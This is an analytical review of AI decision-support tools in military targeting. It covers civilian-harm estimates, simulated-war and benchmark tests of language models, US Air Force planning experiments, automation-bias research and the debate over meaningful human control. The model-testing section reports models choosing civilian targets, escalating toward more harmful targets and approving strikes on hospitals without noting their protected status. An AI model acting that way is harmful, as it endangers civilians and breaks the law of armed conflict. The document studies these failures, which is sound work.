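Low estimates for individual strikes can also add up to a high total. If a force carries out 100 strikes and expects each to kill 0.5 civilians, every strike falls far below a cut-off of 5, but the expected total is 50 deaths. At the reported pace of the American campaign in Iran, a force would hit 100 targets in roughly seven hours.

An estimate of 0.5 deaths could mean a one-in-20 chance of killing ten people. Any single strike would then most likely kill nobody. But if the risks are independent, the chance that all 100 strikes kill nobody is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent.

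Fifty deaths over 100 attacks do not by themselves show a breach, because the proportionality rule applies to each attack. Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified the Protocol that the relevant advantage is the one expected from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. If a commander counts the combined advantage of a coordinated wave of strikes, it seems only consistent to count the combined civilian harm as well. The duty of constant care applies to military operations generally, so a commander who can foresee 50 deaths from a day's plan has reason to look for a different plan.

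Random errors partly cancel out over 100 estimates, but an error built into the software repeats every time. If the model counts the effect of the bomb but ignores the rockets it sets off, it might estimate 0.5 deaths per strike on a rocket store when the true average is 1. Over 100 such strikes, 100 people would die instead of the predicted 50. No single strike would reveal the mistake, because one death after an estimate of 0.5 looks like bad luck. To find it, a force would have to record which tool produced each estimate and compare the total deaths predicted with the total that investigators found.

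### Whether numbers crowd out judgement

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that AI planning tools continue a much older trend of turning legal and ethical judgements into numbers. During the Vietnam War, the US military used a computerised system to score how far the government controlled each village. The scores looked objective, but they rested partly on subjective and manipulated reports. People who rely on such numbers can mistakenly treat whatever is hard to measure as unimportant. When assessing proportionality, they can focus on estimated deaths and overlook injuries, displacement and the loss of a neighbourhood's water supply. Dorsey is concerned that commanders will make decisions that the software's figures support but the law prohibits, and that faster planning will lead to such decisions in many more strikes.

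The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, whose work Dorsey cites, is more concerned with how software shapes reasoning. Woodcock argues that a tool cannot properly advise whether an attack is proportionate. It would compare the attack with patterns in its training data, whereas the rule requires a judgement on the circumstances of the particular attack. It would also turn a qualitative comparison into a statistical one, and it could not appreciate what a human life is worth.

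Commanders also learn from past cases, which weakens the objection about training data. But a good commander can explain why an earlier case is relevant and what is new about this one. Language models can now write such explanations, though a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the model's verdict rests on the right considerations. A more lasting objection is that the law assigns the decision to the people who plan or order the attack. A commander who adopts a model's verdict without weighing the harm has not made that decision, even if the verdict is sound.

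Woodcock's argument also covers tools that only supply information, where it applies directly to systems already in use. Choice architecture is the way options are presented, which influences what people choose. Examples include the list of the three fastest plans for the garage and a screen that shows "4" instead of "0 to 15". A draft legal justification falls somewhere between information and a recommendation, because it gives the lawyer a conclusion along with the facts.

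The best reply is that planners without software also have a choice architecture, and often a worse one. A tired team with 16 minutes may think of three plans, all variations on what it did last time. Software that explores hundreds of plans can find the night strike and, if it sorts by expected harm, will list it first. Dorsey accepts that these tools can help protect civilians in some cases, citing a 2022 study by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses on using AI to reduce civilian harm.

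Avoiding numbers does not protect anyone either, because a commander who has no estimate may forget about the bakery. A screen could use the same data to show the range, the main source of uncertainty and the least harmful plan. Dorsey and Woodcock make a strong case against letting the estimate settle the question, but they do not show that commanders should go without one.

### Tests of language models on targeting decisions

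Drinkall tested how three general-purpose models behaved in a simulated air war. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries over 14 turns, and each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model was run in 30 simulations, ten each set in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea.

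| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The models avoided civilian targets most of the time. Six countries each choosing three actions at random per turn for 14 turns would have made about 42 civilian strikes per simulation. But none of the models avoided civilian targets reliably, and reliability is what matters if an officer may act on the advice. The difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant only between Llama and Gemini.

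Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed casualty value, averaged from three historical attacks. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average value of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Since the values were fixed, the models had shifted towards more harmful targets as the crisis went on, which a test with only a single decision would not have shown.

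The set-up probably encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges, because half of the listed actions were strikes. The casualty values are rough and don't account for the time of day or warnings to civilians. The models also acted as governments, whereas a planning tool advises an officer who can reject its advice. All three models are now much less capable than the best ones.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked each model for a course of action. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the legal constraints in 92 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31 to 38.5 per cent. When the researchers compressed the weakest of these to run on less memory,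 its score fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. An armed force that wants a planning tool to work without a network connection may have to use a small model like these.

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent. Models that identified the relevant legal constraint usually complied with it, so most violations seem to have come from failing to identify it. The small models, for example, often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning their protected status. The large commercial models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack had several competing objectives.

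These scores depend heavily on how Li and colleagues measured proportionality. Three experts in military law turned the rule into a checklist based on earlier cases, and three language models then applied the checklist and voted. A high score therefore shows agreement with the checklist, which is an attempt to reduce the judgement to a procedure. All three of these models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, were also among the nine models tested.

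Models can identify the rule much more easily than they can apply it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law and ethics, and the best scored about 95 per cent. One question describes a strike that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions, so a model can answer correctly without determining whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

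GPT-4o scored 95.4 per cent on these questions, one of the two highest scores. In Drinkall's simulations, the same model chose at least one purely civilian target in about a third of the runs. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but a procurement officer who saw only the question scores would be badly misled about how the model behaved in the simulations.

### Human and machine planning in US Air Force experiments

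The US Air Force has compared human and machine planners in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second experiment, in 2025, staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor for the weather. Reviewers need more expertise to catch such errors than to catch absurd ones.

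According to Air University's account of the experiment, the software was about as accurate as the human planners after only two weeks of development. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. That is encouraging for the developers, but it also shows how much a single design decision can affect every plan a tool produces.

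In the third experiment, in September 2025, the machines clearly outperformed human planners. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that the best tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid. Human planners typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the standard. Older warnings that people must check the machine's plans because people plan better do not fit these results. A human reviewer may still catch errors in the machine's plans, even though unaided humans made far more errors on this task.

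The comparison favours the machines in some respects. It sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not typically cover this kind of scenario. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. These limits make the size of the gap uncertain but are unlikely to explain all of it.

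Later experiments have so far added little evidence about accuracy. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that early results from a larger trial in May 2026 again showed much faster decisions, though analysis was still under way in July. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another trial, reported in September 2026, in which a Space Force officer led a joint crew.

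The published DASH results do not include civilian harm. According to Henley, the tools in the third experiment took account of risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. A plan to bomb the garage at noon could meet all of those requirements and still kill 15 people in the queue. The Air Force could test how the software affects civilian harm with much the same set-up, by adding civilians to the scenario and giving the same targets to planners with and without the software. It could then compare the expected harm of each group's chosen plans and count how often each group found the night strike.

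## Human approval under time pressure: what the experiments and the workload show

A person still has to approve the strike, however good the plan and the casualty estimate. The approval is a formality if that person would have given it whatever the file contained, and a conscientious officer can start approving strikes this way without noticing. Psychologists have studied the problem for decades, mostly in aviation and medicine. More recently, researchers have tested it, sometimes with military participants, on tasks that involve telling enemies from friends or civilians.

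### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should raise doubt. For example, an officer might approve an attack on a clinic that the software has labelled a command post, although the photograph shows ambulances outside. The officer might also fail to look for clinics because the software has not flagged one. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe a mental shortcut behind this bias and also a motive, which is that someone who defers to a machine can share the blame with it if the strike goes wrong.

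Anchoring is the pull that the first figure or suggestion a person sees has on their judgement. Researchers measure the weight a person gives to advice by dividing how far their estimate moves towards the advice by the initial gap between the two. Suppose an officer would have estimated 10 civilian deaths but settles on 7 after seeing the software's estimate of 4. The officer has moved 3 of a possible 6, a weight of 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that giving advice half weight is generally rational if the advice is independent of one's own estimate. But an officer who sees the 4 first may never form the estimate of 10, and then nobody can tell how far the software moved the result.

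Loss of skill takes longer. Dobos and colleagues discuss the worry that people who seldom make hard ethical decisions lose the ability to make them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling". Direct evidence from targeting staff is lacking. The nearest result comes from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, in which people did a classification task with help from a biased AI and kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. They had picked up errors rather than lost a skill, but targeting staff could also keep making a faulty system's errors after it was switched off.

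Shared review can fail even if every reviewer is competent. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each catch 80 per cent of wrong files when they check independently. Of 1,000 wrong files, 8 get past all three. If each reviewer assumes the others have checked and so catches only 20 per cent, 512 get through. The files carry the same three signatures in both cases. The experiments described below tested people one at a time, so they don't show how often this happens.

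Faster proposals also put pressure on the people who approve them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper as saying that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. A former Israeli military leader said one machine-learning tool compressed a week's work into 30 minutes, according to the Washington Post story in the NZ Herald. The same story says reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was derived. A leader who doesn't know whether an analyst or a model produced a finding has less basis for deciding how closely to question it.

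### Two early experiments with civilians

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had told participants that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

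The first experiment had 135 participants and the second, which ran online, had 423. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment. In the second it fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance.

Participants had good reason to switch, though, because they only half remembered the picture and believed the robot was better at the task. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds. In the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was to overrate the robot. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures,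 but an officer who can't see the evidence and doesn't know the software's error rate is in much the same position.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. Most could then change their answer after receiving advice, which was randomly right or wrong and was labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

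Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With advice from the AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. When the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, people switched most often on the human analyst's advice, so some of the apparent deference to machines is deference to advice in general.

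### What military participants did

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those figures seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. An analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, which adjusted for practice scores and other differences, found rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

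The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, but this had little effect on the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI may explain the result, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and the two surveys were three years apart.

The same paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, which would make distrust far more common than over-trust. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But the percentages rest on 516 rounds, which is close to the expected number of rounds with AI advice of any kind. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine conditions, that number would be about 524. The count therefore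 seems to include cadets who had rejected nothing, because their first answer was right, the AI gave the same answer and they kept it.

Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes experiments with a replica of a decision support system used in targeting. The sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), who ran the study with two colleagues, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though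 Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

The experiment compared sources, so participants' greater reluctance does not show that they could tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The result also seems at odds with the 20 seconds per target that one officer reported from Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong, but both the reports and the experimental result could be right, since participants had no quota of targets to meet.

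In Australia, Dobos and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets film clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The cadets had to decide whether to fire a simulated gun. Some clips carried labels like those from object-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. In one set of clips, they made the correct decision much less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, which is the kind of mistake a correct label should prevent. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect.

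Advice on moral questions has a stronger effect. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, 49 per cent of those with a robot and 48 per cent of those with a human changed their choice. Nearly all of them changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the changes may have come simply from being asked again. The near-identical figures suggest that these cadets responded to having an adviser, whether robot or human.

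Operators can also cause deaths by rejecting correct information. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

The likeliest explanation for these mixed results is how easily people could check the advice themselves, though the studies differ in other ways too. Holbrook's participants could no longer see the evidence and followed the robot most of the time. The Australian cadets could watch the stranger's hands and ignored the labels, and the West Point cadets could check the wings and tail and seldom followed wrong advice. In the nine-country survey, people who received AI advice switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds,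 where the pictures showed less. A reviewer who has only the software's summary of a target is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the Australian cadets.

Training reduces people's tendency to accept wrong AI advice but doesn't eliminate it. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger and led the experts to give the AI more weight. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI was wrong, trained tutors who saw only its label were also wrong 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for people without that training.

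A targeting cell differs from all these experiments in ways that could raise or lower reliance. The risk of real deaths should make people more careful, as the Israeli result suggests. But the aircraft surveys and the drone simulation gave bad advice very often, while a deployed system might be right nine times out of ten. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 50 correct files has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Unlike cadets in a survey, targeting staff may also have a commander waiting for the list. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a force instructs staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors belong to the organisation and not to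 the operator.

### How many reviewers 1,000 targets need

If 1,000 targets each need 30 minutes of one person's attention, the review takes 500 hours, which is one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. That assumes no breaks, no meetings and no file that takes longer than planned. If a cell of 20 people had to do it all in one shift, each target would get less than ten minutes.

| Targets to review in one day (illustrative) | Review time for each | Total hours | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
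|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new targets | 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| 1,000 new targets, two independent reviewers | 2 × 30 minutes | 1,000 | 125 |
| 340 new targets, the average daily pace in Iran | 30 minutes | 170 | 22 |
| 800 prepared earlier and 200 new | 5 minutes for the earlier ones, 30 for the new | 167 | 21 |

The last row shows why the rate of strikes is not the rate of review. Armed forces prepare many targets long before they attack them, so dividing a day's strikes by the number of staff on duty can make review look more hurried than it was. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts, announced in 2019, that built a bank of targets because the air force had run out of them within weeks in earlier conflicts. The calculation can also understate the work, because reviewers spend time on targets they reject. If they reject a third, they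 have to examine 1,500 to approve 1,000.

Preparing targets early does not solve the problem unless someone checks them again. Planning for the Minab strike was compressed, but the target record was already years old. This is why reviewers still need to spend five minutes on each of the 800 earlier targets in the table.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Showing data age and uncertainty** is easy to do, but the evidence for it is indirect. The West Point cadets responded to how well the adviser had been tested, and more detail about the sources made the Israeli personnel as willing to approve strikes proposed by the software as those proposed by a human officer. That is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. Explanations can also mislead. In *AI Knows Best?*, the trained tutors' advantage over other people was no longer significant when the AI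 supplied written reasoning alone. A date is harder to misread than an argument, but none of these experiments tested the effect of showing one.

**Requiring a judgement before the recommendation appears.** There is more evidence on this remedy, but it is mixed. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people slow down and think reduced over-reliance. They suggest a period of deliberation before the AI's advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. Showing it only on request depends on people knowing when they need help, a weakness that *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) finds in many such measures. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that recommendations led people to say yes on weaker evidence, even though overall performance did not change. In targeting, that shift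 would mean missing fewer real targets and approving more false ones.

Yet Holbrook's participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave way. Recording a judgement early gives little protection if that judgement is a guess. Reviewers need to see the raw evidence first, and should have to name the new fact that justifies any change of mind. If this adds ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets need another 21 reviewers. Greipl, writing for the Lieber Institute, expects that forcing people to engage with the output will help but will not be enough, because the system's assumptions have already shaped what they see.

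**Planting errors to test reviewers.** Airport security services test screeners by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. The same method would give a targeting cell an estimate it otherwise lacks, of how many wrong files its reviewers miss. Suppose supervisors plant 50 wrong files and reviewers catch 20, or 40 per cent. If the reviewers also catch 30 wrong files that were not planted, the best estimate is that there were 75 such files and 45 got through. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting would also make errors less rare, which might keep reviewers alert. The military experiments above did not test this method, and a force that tried it would need a reliable way to remove every planted file before it reached a launch crew.

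**Limiting targets per reviewer.** If each review takes 30 minutes, one person can review 16 targets in an eight-hour shift, and 20 people can review 320. Under that limit, a commander who wants 1,000 targets reviewed in a shift must find 43 more reviewers or leave 680 targets for another day. Nadibaidze argues in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* that analysts and operators need time and space to deliberate, and the larger errors among hurried pathologists support this. However, none of these studies tested a cap, and Rosbach and colleagues note that other research on time pressure has found both more and less reliance on automation. A cap could still be worth having because it would show the person who ordered the strikes that there are too few reviewers. It would also slow the campaign, which matters to Shereshevsky because even with perfect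 review, a force could destroy far more lawful targets than it could once have found. Any cap would have to exempt real emergencies.

A log of which recommendations reviewers rejected, and why, would show whether human approval ever changes anything and let engineers learn which kinds of recommendation fail. The experiments recorded every rejection, but none tested whether keeping such a log improves later decisions. Interpreting the rejection rate also requires knowing how often the recommendations were wrong, which planted errors or later investigations could reveal. The log also needs protection from the chain of command, because it would identify reviewers who reject many files. Those reviewers will look slow if superiors judge staff by the number of targets they produce, as one of +972 Magazine's sources said they did.

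## What meaningful human control requires, and whether decision support can meet it

A cap on targets per reviewer only makes sense if the reviewer is supposed to contribute something. Since 2013, people debating autonomous weapons have disagreed about how much a person must contribute. The debate centres on "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that humans must have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to direct it and answer for it.

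### From a British policy paper to the UN

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, promised Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was less definite. In a 2011 note on unmanned aircraft, ministry staff described a drone that looks for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor. They wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

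Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), which introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", addresses this ambiguity. Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the provision of Additional Protocol I on reviewing new weapons. It pointed out that someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information, including why any particular object was suggested as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

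The phrase soon entered the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which states hold under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion in May 2014, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Human Rights Watch saw emerging agreement that the issue should be central to the talks.

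The talks concerned weapons that select their own targets, but the reasoning behind the phrase applies more widely. Article 36 (2016) derived the idea of meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. This also applies to a person who approves targets from a decision support system in the same way.

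### Why there is no agreed definition

Part of the difficulty is that "meaningful human control" is ambiguous. UNIDIR noted that "meaningful" is subjective, and that "control" could mean that an operator makes every critical decision or that engineers have built a weapon reliable enough to need no operator at each attack. People also disagree about whether humans should control individual attacks, as Article 36 proposed, the weapon system as a whole, or only its "critical functions", the ICRC's term for acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

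People also want human control for different reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) want it for three: to prevent breaches of IHL, to make it possible to hold somebody accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. A very reliable weapon might prevent breaches without a moral agent deciding who dies. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a related disagreement about the legal status of human control. Some people see it as a design principle that helps armed forces obey existing law. Others see it as a separate rule, which could prohibit a weapon even if its users complied with every existing rule.

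Meaningful human control is also hard to define because states have weapons they want to keep. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to stop the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a rock can't be recalled once it is thrown. At least 30 countries also had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a separate human decision for each one. A definition strict enough for the campaigners could outlaw weapons that few people object to, but loosening it to allow those weapons might also allow much of what the campaigners want to ban.

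Article 36 deliberately left the content of "meaningful human control" open, calling the term a "placeholder" in *Evaluating Human Control*. It wanted states to agree on the content, but they have not done so. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, write that the consensus extends only to the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on lethal force. The CCW talks have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which also leaves open what that control requires.

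### One target, two minutes and no sources

Horowitz and Scharre describe an extreme case in which a person in a room presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. Everyone agrees that this person's control is far from meaningful, even though a human fires every shot.

A more realistic case is harder to judge. Suppose software ranks a house third on a list of 40 possible targets. The screen shows the house's coordinates, the label "command post", a score of 0.91, a two-line summary and an estimate that the strike would kill two civilians. The officer on duty has trained on the software and may reject any target, but cannot open the images, intercepts or reports behind the summary. There is no emergency, and nobody else has examined the sources. The officer approves the strike after two minutes.

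Horowitz and Scharre set three conditions for meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They must have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. And the force must have designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

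The officer makes a conscious decision, and two minutes is not necessarily too short. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a fighter pilot has meaningful control when firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, even with seconds to decide and relying only on sensors and computers. But the pilot may have no time for a better check, whereas the force could watch the house for hours. A two-line summary cannot establish who uses the house now, so the officer lacks the information to judge whether the strike is lawful. The training condition is met, and the testing condition could be met if the tests covered houses in a similar place.

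Horowitz and Scharre also allow operators to rely on other people's decisions, as long as they don't do so blindly. A pilot, for example, may bomb a target that lawyers and staff have approved. The same two minutes might be enough if an analyst had studied the images and intercepts that morning and the officer knew what the analyst had checked. But here the officer is relying on a ranking, not on a decision made by a person.

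*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a philosophical theory of moral responsibility, on which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats the humans and the machine together as one decision process and sets two necessary conditions for human control over it, tracking and tracing.

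The first, tracking, requires the process to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, the process would have to register whether there were children at the target. A good record is not enough for tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

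For the house, tracking depends on whether the strike would still have gone ahead if the command post had moved out last week and a family had moved in. If the software relies on older intercepts and the officer can't see a recent image, the strike would have gone ahead, so tracking fails even if the house really is a command post.

Tracing requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who understands what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Without such a person, nobody has meaningful control. The responsibility can lie in an earlier choice, as with a driver who is too drunk to control the car but chose to drink before driving. Tracing can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Programmers may know the software's limits but assume that commanders will take the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that responsibility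 but overestimate the software. For example, an engineer might know that most of the system's flags in cities are wrong, while the officer reads a score of 0.91 as a 91 per cent chance that a flag is correct.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should not make this check unduly difficult. An officer who accepts a post working from a screen that does not show sources may therefore bear some responsibility for accepting it, and the screen's designer may bear more. Control in this sense does not guarantee a lawful attack. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon against civilians has meaningful control over it, and is culpable because of that control.

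**Control across the process.** *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that any analysis should begin with how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. An ICRC blog article, *Autonomous Weapons* (2018), questions whether even the operator of a manned weapon has the direct control that people assume. The pilot who bombs a fixed target may have had no part in identifying or selecting it, because control is spread across the whole targeting cycle. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) concludes that meaningful human control is not the only or the best way to describe the human role.

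On this view, the length of the final approval matters less than what people did in the hours or days before it. They did nothing in the case of the house, so the process as a whole lacks control. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, uses a similar idea to argue that even weapons without direct human input can often be lawful, if states follow steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use the weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that having a procedure does not make commanders able to make every assessment it requires. Spreading control across stages can also hide its absence, as at Minab, where the site went through several reviews and still reached the strike list as a naval facility.

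An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania keeps the original phrase but gives it this wider scope, treating human control as the set of structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command". It credits the new term to a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who borrowed the idea of instructions written in advance from medicine. Its own version is based on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to a subordinate. The paper argues that constant supervision wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

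They illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to report any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails to get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway to save the soldier's life, and the commander approves once the message arrives.

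For the house, the orders given at the start would matter more than the approval at the end. A commander might, for example, have barred the software from nominating any house without an image from the past 24 hours. Nobody did, so this account also finds a failure. The idea would be hard to apply to targeting, because a commander can approve the vehicle's detour afterwards but cannot undo a strike on a family. The limits on verification would have to be ones that the machine could never relax on its own, which brings back much of what Hepworth and colleagues want to abandon.

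The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard applies to weapon systems, so it does not clearly cover software that ranks targets for someone else to attack. If it did cover such software, a screen that hides the sources behind a ranking would be hard to defend, because it leaves the officer little to judge. But an official could still call two minutes of review appropriate, and the standard has no test that would show otherwise.

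The ICRC addresses decision support more directly. Since 2019 it has maintained that AI should support, not replace, the people who make decisions in armed conflict, and that human judgement must govern decisions with serious consequences for people's lives. The officer formally makes the decision about the house but lacks the facts needed for a legal judgement.

| Account | What holds | What fails | What would repair it |
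|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | A person starts the attack | Information on why the house is on the list | Access to the reasons and sources |
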